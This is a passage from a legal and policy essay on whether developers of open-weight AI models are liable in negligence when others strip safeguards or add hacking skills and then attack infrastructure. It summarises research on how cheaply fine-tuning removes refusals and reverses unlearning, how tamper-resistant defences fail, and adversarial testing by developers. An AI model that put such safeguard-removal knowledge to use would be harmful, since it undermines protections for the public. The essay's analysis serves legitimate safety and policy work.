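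Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels and kept selling anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces Justice Elena Kagan's unanimous opinion at length. She accepted that such sales took place, that the manufacturers knew about them, and that they could plausibly have done more to prevent them, but concluded that this did not make them accomplices. Mexico also complained that the companies had not made their guns' serial numbers impossible to deface. The Court answered that federal law did not require this and that failing to do it did not amount to joining in the crime. A serial number that a criminal can file off is much like a safeguard that B can strip for $300. If the grid operator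 accused A of aiding and abetting D, it would very probably lose.

But the operator does not have to make that accusation. Mexico relied on aiding and abetting because a 2005 federal statute, which AI developers cannot invoke, bars most negligence suits against gun makers over criminal misuse. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, the Court had no occasion to consider whether the manufacturers had been negligent. The decision also left open whether the crimes broke the chain of responsibility. The appeals court had found that the manufacturers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's injuries (a cause close enough for the law to count), according to the Congressional Research Service. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the Supreme Court found it unnecessary to address the point. The appeals court's finding is weak authority because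 the Court reversed the judgment on other grounds, but the justices did not reject it.

In 2026 the Court twice more narrowed liability for helping others do wrong. In March it threw out a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. *ISPs Off the Hook* (Jones Day, 2026) explains that Cox would have been liable only if it had intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by tailoring its service to it, and that knowing about it was not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of secondary liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). In June the Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco, whose surveillance technology had allegedly helped China persecute members of Falun Gong. That case concerned two human-rights statutes, and the Court held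 that one of them does not cover aiding and abetting at all (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action*, 2026).

The plaintiffs in all four cases tried to hold a supplier liable for someone else's wrong, whereas a plaintiff suing A for negligence would try to hold it liable for its own. Negligence is also mainly state law, and state courts have the last word on it, so none of these rulings binds a state judge deciding whether A was careless. The judge may still find them persuasive, and one who shares the Court's worry about ordinary merchants could decide that A owed the operator no duty, however foreseeable the attack was.

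### The argument for liability, premise by premise

The case against A in B's version of the story runs as follows.

1. A could expect some people to remove the model's safeguards.
2. A could expect somebody to use an unguarded copy for a serious crime that the model makes easier.
3. D's attack was a crime of that kind.
4. If A's release was careless, the danger of such crimes is what made it careless.
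5. A later crime does not end the responsibility of someone whose carelessness lay in ignoring the danger of it.

So if A was careless and its model made a difference to the attack, A is liable even though B and D acted by their own choice.

The premise about crime has good support. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgements of the danger, will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The model gpt-oss-120b had three million downloads a month, and if one in a million went to somebody like D, that would be three a month. A developer can be nearly certain that such a person exists without knowing who it is.

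A's own safeguards count against it on foreseeability too, because a developer trains a model to refuse to help with attacks on infrastructure only if it expects somebody to ask. Even the AI Alliance's 2024 complaint that fine-tuning could introduce almost anything to a model helps the plaintiff, since it is hard to make that complaint and then claim that harmful fine-tuning was a surprise.

Nobody can predict every use of a model. This is the usual objection, and Li and Y Combinator both raised it against SB 1047, but liability requires only that the original developer could have foreseen the kind of harm. The developer would have a real defence if a modified version caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. A cyberattack on a power grid would not support that defence, because it is one of the most familiar examples of what could go wrong.

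A better version of the objection is that a general-purpose model can help with almost anything, so almost every kind of misuse is foreseeable in outline, including fraud, harassment and forged homework. If foreseeability were enough for liability, A would be liable for all of it. As with ordinary merchants, this is a good reason not to treat foreseeability as sufficient. A maker of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings, but it wins in court because selling kitchen knives is not careless. The same reasoning should apply to A. Foreseeability is fairly easy to establish, and most of the dispute is about whether publishing this model, with these safeguards, was careless.

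### How cheap and common the removal of safeguards is

The premise that people will remove safeguards is the easiest to check, because several teams of researchers had done it by the end of 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises their results. Besides the team that spent under $200 on Llama 2, one team needed roughly a hundred training examples, and another removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer can at least detect the customer and cut off access. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a developer should expect some modifiers to weaken them by accident.

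Those studies are old, and developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with modest results so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, found that fewer than 100 examples could reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to make a model resist harmful modification. Casper and colleagues measure resistance in training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. People who invent defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold out for only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to modify, which is less money than B spent.

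Removing safeguards is also common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, though the figure is imprecise and is a small share of the models on Hugging Face. It is also weak evidence of motive, since many of these people may have just wanted a chatbot that lectured them less. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated criminals. But a criminal without the skill can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

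All this very strongly supports the prediction that people will modify the model. A developer that published weights in 2026 and claimed not to expect anyone to remove the safeguards would be ignoring three years of published results. Whether serious harm follows depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, which varies from model to model.

### A removed safeguard and a new skill

In B's case, A can check for dangerous abilities in advance by testing a copy of the model that does not refuse. If the tests show that the model can attack a power grid, A knows that the danger exists and that exposing it takes very little effort. If A never ran the tests, a court can still ask what a reasonable developer would have expected.

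C's case is different because A's model, as released, could not have carried out the attack. A could certainly expect somebody to try to make the model better at hacking, since security firms have good commercial reasons to do so. It is much less clear that A could expect $2 million of work to be enough, because that depends on how close the model already was to being able to carry out the attack. If it regularly completed 28 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack like the one the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, A should expect a competent team to be able to get it to complete the rest. If it always stalled at the fifth step, C's success would be far more surprising.

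A developer can also investigate this. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an adversary might, and that the resulting versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such a result would be A's best evidence in C's case, provided the test was about as ambitious as C's project. A developer that spends $50,000 on adversarial fine-tuning learns little about what someone could do with $2 million. Casper and colleagues also warn that results vary with many details of the attack, and that simple modifications can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Researchers don't yet understand these hidden abilities well in open-weight models. A test that finds no high capability therefore makes C's success less foreseeable, but not unforeseeable.

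How specifically the modification is described hardly matters for B, but it could decide C's case. A could probably expect somebody to add a dangerous hacking skill, but it may well have been unable to expect this skill, at this price, from this starting point. If C is an honest security firm and D stole the derivative, A would have to expect the theft as well as the training. E's case has the same difficulties on a larger scale. A can expect serious companies to build on its model, as Cursor did on Kimi K2.5, but it has little basis for predicting what a $15 million retraining will produce.

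### Does publishing risk tests make a developer easier to sue?

Suppose A removes the safeguards from a copy of its model, tests it, finds that it can break into poorly defended networks, and publishes both the finding and the weights. After D's attack, the grid operator's lawyers would show the jury A's report. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect companies' acknowledgements of misuse to count as evidence that it was foreseeable, and a detailed test result is a much more specific acknowledgement than a general warning. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise A to publish nothing, or not to run the test.

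Few developers currently publish tests of deliberately tampered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 families of open-weight models, including the most downloaded text models of 2025 and several image and video generators, and found a report of such tests only for gpt-oss. They suggest that developers may not be running these tests, may be running them without saying so, or may lack effective methods. Fear of lawsuits could also keep developers from publishing, though nobody has shown that it does.

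A would gain very little in B's case by keeping its results private. The published research already makes the removal of safeguards foreseeable, whatever A says about its own model. American courts can also order a defendant to hand over internal documents, so A might have to disclose the results anyway. And a good result would help the defence, so A would want the jury to see it.

Refusing to test is also risky, since van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a departure from an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. This argument is weaker for now, because if only one family in 16 comes with such a report, A can say that it did what nearly everyone else did. But courts don't treat an industry's habits as conclusive, and Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models should do extra testing before release because others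 can fine-tune away the protections.

The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger in C's case. A cannot learn from any published study what its own new model would do after $2 million of specialised training. It could find out only by running an expensive test, and a bad result would leave a record that A expected harm that had previously been only a vague possibility. A developer that cared only about lawsuits might reasonably prefer not to know. Liability for foreseeable harm therefore gives developers the least reason to test for added skills, where their own tests would reveal the most, unless the law also requires those tests or rewards developers for running them.

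## Control: what the developer can do before and after release

A developer that foresees a danger is negligent only if it could reasonably have done something about it. Once A has published its weights, it can do very little, because it cannot see who is running the model or repair copies on other people's computers. In NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibiting open-weight models, companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

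### The argument from control

Many people conclude that A should not answer for what happens next, because it seems unfair to blame somebody for what they could not prevent. When B stripped the safeguards and D attacked the grid, A could not prevent either act, whereas B and D could have stopped. The AI Alliance relied on this reasoning in 2024 when it asked California to limit developers' duties to what they can control.

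Buytaert (2026), the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, states the principle in *Responsibility follows control*. He points out that someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal controls that site, and that the Drupal project is not responsible merely because a fraudster used its code. He applies the principle to everyone involved with an AI model. Users control deliberate misuse, the builders of a product control which tools and data the model can reach, and the model's developer controls training, testing and release. He also accepts that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. Under his principle, then, A can still be responsible for what it did before publication.

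A developer that cannot recall a model after release should still check it beforehand, and if anything should check more carefully because it will have no second chance. According to Özcan and colleagues, the people who drafted the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognised that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so they encouraged developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users.

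A also chose to give up later control, since it could have hosted the model instead. If responsibility depended only on the control a developer still had when the harm occurred, A could avoid responsibility by publishing the weights. A rival that kept the power to intervene would then be in a worse legal position than A, which is hard to defend.

This reply has limits, because every manufacturer gives up control of what it sells, and selling is not careless in itself. Buytaert mentions that in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The bar does not control what the customer does afterwards, but it could see that the customer was drunk and refuse to serve them. A cannot see who downloads its model, so if A was at fault, the fault must lie in the model itself or in the decision to offer it to everybody.

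### Control over the model, the modifier and the release

People who argue about control often run together three things that A might control.

| Control over | Before release | After A publishes the weights | After A releases a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Full | None over downloaded copies | A can patch, filter or withdraw it |
| The modifier | None | Almost none, apart from licence terms | A can vet customers, inspect their training data and close accounts |
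| The decision to release | Full | None, because A cannot reverse it | A can reverse it |

Critics call liability unfair mostly because the developer can't control the person who modifies the model. The case for liability rests on the fact that the developer fully controlled the model and its release until the day it was published.

A developer that hosts its model has more opportunities to prevent harm, and therefore more opportunities to be careless. If B had removed the safeguards through A's own fine-tuning service, the grid operator could ask why A's checks had missed it. A might have a good answer, because customers can disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting it reliably as an unsolved problem. Thinking Machines, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse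 than access to the finished model alone, but expects the risk to stay below that of publishing the weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can try to keep it from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the training data. Even if B then removed the refusals, the model might provide little of that material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In one version they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In another they had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.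 They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

The filtered models did much worse on these questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. A modifier with B's budget could have afforded the attack on a model of that size but would have recovered little of the knowledge.

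C has more money than B. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the data set and tests they used. That cost would stop B, but it is a tenth of C's budget.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, improved the method by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These fractions don't measure how hard the filter is to undo. When they fine-tuned their models on medical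 text, all of them eventually caught up with the unfiltered model. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did for a model treated with a leading unlearning method. But as a share of the original training, the amount needed fell as models grew, and A's model is vastly larger than any of these.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. D, who already connects the model to outside tools, could supply it with technical manuals.

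Filtering training data may do little to prevent an attack on a power grid. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biology depends partly on findings in particular documents, which a developer can leave out. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging the skills that defenders need. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model was no worse at biology than would otherwise be expected. A court could reasonably expect A to consider filtering, particularly for biology, but it would be hard to show that better filtering would have stopped D.

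### Making safeguards resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. This addresses B directly, but so far it does not work well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including several with added defences, and broke the safeguards of every one while leaving its abilities largely intact. Casper and colleagues add that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

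A developer would hardly be careless to leave out a defence that someone modifying the model could break in an afternoon, and including it would not have changed the outcome. The developer would have a weaker case if it installed such a defence and then used it to justify publishing a model it knew to be dangerous without it.

Even if A could make the model's refusals impossible to remove, that would do little to stop C, who is adding a skill. To stop C, A would need a model that cannot be taught certain things, however much good data the modifier has. Researchers are working on this, but nobody has shown that it would work against a project of C's size.

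### Attacking the model before release

A cannot rely on its safeguards surviving, so it needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most thorough published attempt to find this out. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. C fits this description closely, while E's $15 million exceeds the budget.

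They first did what B does, rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. The model kept its general abilities. Then they did what C does and trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialised data. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and hacking tools and trained it on 264 practice challenges of the kind used in security competitions.

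The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It barely improved on hacking and still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous. Without hints, it failed all five exercises in a simulated network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and judged the model below the company's danger thresholds.

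This test was about as ambitious as C's project, so results like these would help A in C's case as well as B's, but only for the model A had tested. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack without any such training, so a developer releasing a comparable model could not rely on OpenAI's 2025 results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their scaffolding was simple and their data were limited, with no real, previously unknown software flaws, and C could improve on both.

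A test lets A learn what it is about to publish while it can still decide not to, though the test does not make the model any safer. Testing is probably the most important precaution in a negligence case, because a developer that skips it gives up the only kind of control it has without knowing what it is releasing.

Other developers have begun to run such tests. Thinking Machines commissioned four outside organisations to examine Inkling, its first open-weight model, released in July 2026. The company also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and found that they offered attackers nothing that existing open models didn't already offer. As described, that experiment covers B's modification but not C's. The company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing, but in *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the main model's documentation much shorter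 than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

Testing practice is still uneven. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They object that each developer judges its own releases, with no shared standard. A shared standard would also help a court, which could then compare A's testing with something other than A's own idea of what was enough.

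### Releasing in stages

A can release a model in stages. It can give access first to selected security experts, then to paying customers through a monitored service, then to customers who want to fine-tune the model on A's servers, and only then publish the weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners examined the model first. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

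Releasing a model in stages provides time and information, but it doesn't stop B from stripping the safeguards for $300 once the weights are out. Defenders with early access can look for flaws in their own systems and repair them, as Anthropic allowed selected organisations to do with its closed model Claude Mythos Preview. If the grid operator repairs the flaw that D would have used, it no longer matters whether D's copy of the model came from B, C or E. This works only if the operator gets access or receives the repairs, and acts in time.

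Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful stage against C, because A can watch what skilled customers manage to add to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using this stage to prepare for open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. An honest security firm might show A within weeks that a small project can produce a powerful hacking model, but a patient criminal would wait until A released the weights.

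No one knows how long each stage should last. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A court could more easily fault A for skipping the stages than for ending them a month too soon.

### When no safeguard would have worked

Suppose A has filtered its data, tested the model and released it in stages to trusted partners. The tests show that $2 million of further training would produce a model able to attack a power grid, and no known safeguard would prevent it. Does A owe the public anything more?

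To win, the grid operator would normally have to identify a precaution that A should have taken and that would have avoided the loss. No safeguard meets that description, and A could soundly argue that the law cannot demand an impossible one. But A could also have taken the precaution of not publishing the weights. If the duty of care ended wherever safeguards failed, developers would owe the least care for the models that are most dangerous and hardest to protect.

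SB 1047 would have expressly forbidden developers to release a model while an unreasonable risk remained. Tse and colleagues take a similar position in a framework that sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and fit for full release, only if the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The developer should restrict or stage access to a model in the yellow zone and suspend the release of one in the red zone. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. But the framework is voluntary, and they regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled.

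In an ordinary negligence case, the question would be whether a reasonable developer, knowing what A knew, would have published the weights. Judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If publishing the weights raised the chance of a $600 million attack by one percentage point, the expected harm would be $6 million. If A withheld them, it could still offer the model as a hosted service, so the public would lose only what openness adds, such as the freedom to run the model on private data, study its workings or build a product on it as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. For a popular model, that loss could easily exceed $6 million. If the added risk were ten percentage points, the expected harm would be $60 million, and A would find it much harder to justify publishing. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and a jury would be considering them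 after the attack, when the danger looks obvious.

NVIDIA's letter would support the objection that withholding the weights weakens security, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This objection is serious, but giving defenders early access partly answers it without giving D the weights.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought one was only a matter of time. His test is for government bans, and an American civil court would require less than clear evidence. A would still raise his second condition, because withholding its model would have protected nobody if D could have downloaded an equally capable one from somebody else.

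OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on this comparison when they decided to publish. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level of capability without any single one appearing to make much difference. A developer that compares its model only with those already available may therefore never find a reason to stop releasing new ones.

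## Causation: did the original model make the difference?

A can also use the comparison with rival models as a defence in court. Even if a jury decides that publishing the weights was careless and that a crime like D's was foreseeable, A can argue that D would have attacked the grid anyway, using somebody else's model. People don't normally owe damages for carelessness that made no difference to the harm.

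### But-for cause

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The Supreme Court opinion *Paroline v. United States* (Kennedy, 2014) separates this from the question of whether the link between act and harm is close enough to justify liability, which courts often decide by asking what was foreseeable. Its example is a crime victim who has a car accident on the way to her therapist. She would not have made the trip without the crime, so the crime is a but-for cause of the accident, but it would be strange to make the criminal pay for it.

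An act can also fail the but-for test even when the harm was foreseeable. A may have expected criminals to use its model to attack power grids, but if D got in by guessing an employee's password and did not need the model, A did not cause the blackout.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, explains that the "conduct" being tested is the defendant's culpable act or omission. If A's fault was publishing the weights at all, the jury has to ask what would have happened if they had stayed on A's servers. If A's only fault was training the refusals badly, the jury has to imagine better refusals, which B would probably have removed just as easily. The operator would therefore do much better to argue that the release itself was careless.

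The operator must also show that A's conduct was more likely than not a cause. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, A wins.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what search engines, textbooks and other models already allow. It is a forecast about attacks in general, whereas a court applying the but-for test examines one past attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating how much the models add.

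Suppose the yearly chance of a $600 million attack on the grid is 2% with existing tools and 3% once A publishes its weights, so the marginal risk is one percentage point. Suppose an attack then happens and nobody knows how the attacker did it. If A's release prevents no attacks, two out of three would have happened anyway, so the chance that the release made the difference is one in three. On those figures alone the operator loses, even if the added risk was reason enough not to publish. On statistics alone, the operator wins only if the release more than doubled the risk. If it raised the chance from 2% to 5%, the probability that it made the difference would be 60%. Evidence about D in particular, such as failed attempts before A's release, could change the answer in either direction.

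The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk to decide whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from other technologies and less capable AI, and from open-weight models already released. The agency found that no current model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It called the marginal risk from hacking unclear, partly because attackers already had free tools. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future.

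Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that there was a broad consensus on judging openness by marginal risk. But the 2024 findings describe much weaker models than today's. In 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack. The NTIA did not have this evidence of hacking ability, though the result does not show how much the release adds to what attackers could already do. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations fail to compare a model systematically with existing tools, which is the comparison a court would need. They would require the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them.

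### SB 1047's causal wording

SB 1047 covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model or its derivative, but did not define "materially enabled". The phrase suggests that the model's help must have mattered, even if somebody else carried out the attack. The bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) makes three exclusions.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources. The words "ordinary person" were added in August. Calvin explained that the bill would still cover harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, even though every paper was public. The exclusion would give A little protection if D's copy had carried out the attack itself, because the bill treated conducting a cyberattack separately from providing instructions for one.

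Another exclusion dealt with models combined with other software. It would apply if D's scanning tools did all the damage and A's model only tidied up D's notes, because the model would not have materially contributed to what the tools could do, but not if the model chose the targets and wrote the attack code.

The last exclusion covered harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often apply this as a but-for test, asking whether the criminal could "have just caused the harm anyway". Calvin gave a narrower example, a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. None of the three modifiers fits that description, since even E spent only $15 million, a tenth of what A spent on training.

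Under the supporters' summary, A could point to rival models that D could have downloaded. But the bill's exclusion for public information counted only sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative", so a developer of a covered model could not have relied on it by showing that other covered models gave the same instructions. A rival's model trained for $90 million would have counted as a public source, because it fell below the bill's cost threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the successor bill, describes a stricter version of the exclusion, under which the other source cannot be a foundation model at all.

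### Ten comparable models

Suppose that ten developers, including A, have each published a model capable of the attack, and that D would happily use any of them.

| Capable open-weight models available | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A's only | 5% |
| The nine rivals' only | 5% |
| All ten | 5% |

If A withdrew from this market, the risk would stay at 5%, so A's marginal risk is zero, and the same is true of each of the other nine developers. Yet the ten releases together add four percentage points of risk, or $24 million a year in expected damage. Under a strict but-for test, the operator recovers nothing from any developer, because each can truthfully say that its release made no difference.

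Developers use similar reasoning when they decide what to release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models when assessing risk. Meta's policy set its critical threshold at a catastrophe that would not occur without "this particular model". In the ten-model market, no model would reach that threshold. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

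Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts an older baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The table shows an increase of four points against the first baseline and none against the second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release only against earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw those. A regulator can choose the older baseline, but a judge applying the but-for test has less freedom, because the test compares the actual world with the same world without A's carelessness, and the rival models exist in both.

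Courts make exceptions to the but-for test. The Judicial Council's instruction drops it when several independent forces operate at the same time and each would have been enough to cause the harm. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Without the exception, each person who started a fire could blame the other. California courts have extended the exception to cases with more than two causes, where some combinations of them would be enough. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease.

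In such cases, a California jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. English courts use a similar idea, material contribution, which must be more than negligible. If D ran A's model alongside two others, and any two of the three would have been enough to cause the harm, A could be liable even though D could have caused it without A's model.

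But if D used only A's model, the exception doesn't clearly apply. The nine rivals' models were available but, like fires that nobody lit, played no part in the attack. Under California's usual jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so changing the name of the test does not by itself help the operator.

The operator's better argument is that careless developers should not be able to excuse one another. *Paroline v. United States* gives this some support. Thousands of people had possessed images of a woman's childhood abuse, and she sought nearly $3.4 million from a man who had two of them. Justice Kennedy accepted that nobody could show her losses would have been smaller if this man had not had the images. The Court nevertheless turned to what the American Law Institute calls aggregate causation, which treats people as causes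 when their acts combine to do harm. The Court said it would be "nonsensical" to deny compensation to people hurt by many wrongdoers when victims of a single wrongdoer can recover. But it also warned against treating each possessor as the cause of the entire loss. And unlike the nine rival developers, every possessor had taken part in the harm.

The Court was stricter that year in *Burrage*, a case about a drug dealer. According to the Justice Department's *Supplemental Brief for the United States*, a 20-year minimum sentence did not apply where the dealer's drug contributed to a death without being a but-for cause of it, at least where the drug would not have killed on its own. The case concerned a criminal statute, and state judges deciding negligence cases need not follow it, but it shows that contributing to a harm is not always enough.

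A sensible rule would depend on whether the rivals had been careless too. If all ten developers had ignored the same test results, letting each escape liability by pointing to the other nine would defeat the duty of care for all of them. If the other nine had good reason to think their models safe, or had published before anyone could have known of the danger, A's argument is much stronger, because D could have done the same damage without anyone having been careless. Existing doctrine doesn't clearly require this distinction, and a court could reject it.

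A's claim about D also has to be true. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues list conditions under which a substitute leaves the risk of misuse unchanged. The criminal must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. They doubt that these conditions always hold. A closed model is a poorer substitute than an open one, because its provider can refuse D's requests or close D's account.

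"Comparable" models can also differ a great deal. Suppose A's model succeeds in seven attempts out of ten and its best rival in one out of ten. A single attempt with the rival would probably have failed, but ten independent attempts would give D about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the operator noticed none of them.

People also disagree about whether restricting one model merely sends its users to another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives drive demand towards offshore providers and informal channels. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) replies that banned weights would not necessarily be easy to obtain, because criminals mostly depend on hosting sites and cloud companies that American law can reach. Both papers are about policy, but A and the operator would need evidence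 on the same point.

### How much of the skill came from A?

As released, A's model could not carry out the attack, and C's $2 million of training would have been useless without a capable model to train. Both contributions therefore pass the but-for test, provided that C could not have used another base model.

A can be a legal cause of the harm even if C supplied the dangerous part. According to the Judicial Council's notes, even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor. The relative size of the contributions matters mainly when a court divides the damages.

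Money is a poor measure of those contributions. A paid for 98.7% of the combined training, but most of that sum bought abilities unrelated to hacking. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, which suggests that A's share was large. OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss suggest the same for hacking, because specialised training barely helped a model held back by general weaknesses. For biology, a modifier's data might matter more, particularly if the original developer had filtered the subject out of its training data.

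An expert witness could test this by applying C's training to several other base models. If the resulting models were all equally good at hacking, much of the skill would come from C's data, and A's model would be replaceable. If the training worked only on A's model, A's contribution would look much more important. The test would still not show what percentage each developer contributed, because there is no single correct way to divide a result between two ingredients that are both necessary. If C had blended A's model with a rival's by averaging their weights, the experts would also have no reliable method for measuring how much each parent model contributed, according to Casper and colleagues.

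### Tracing an attack to a base model

All of this depends on the operator knowing whose model D used, and after the attack it may have only network logs and fragments of malicious code. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to make harms traceable to their models and derivatives of those models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 model families and found no mention of tracing techniques.

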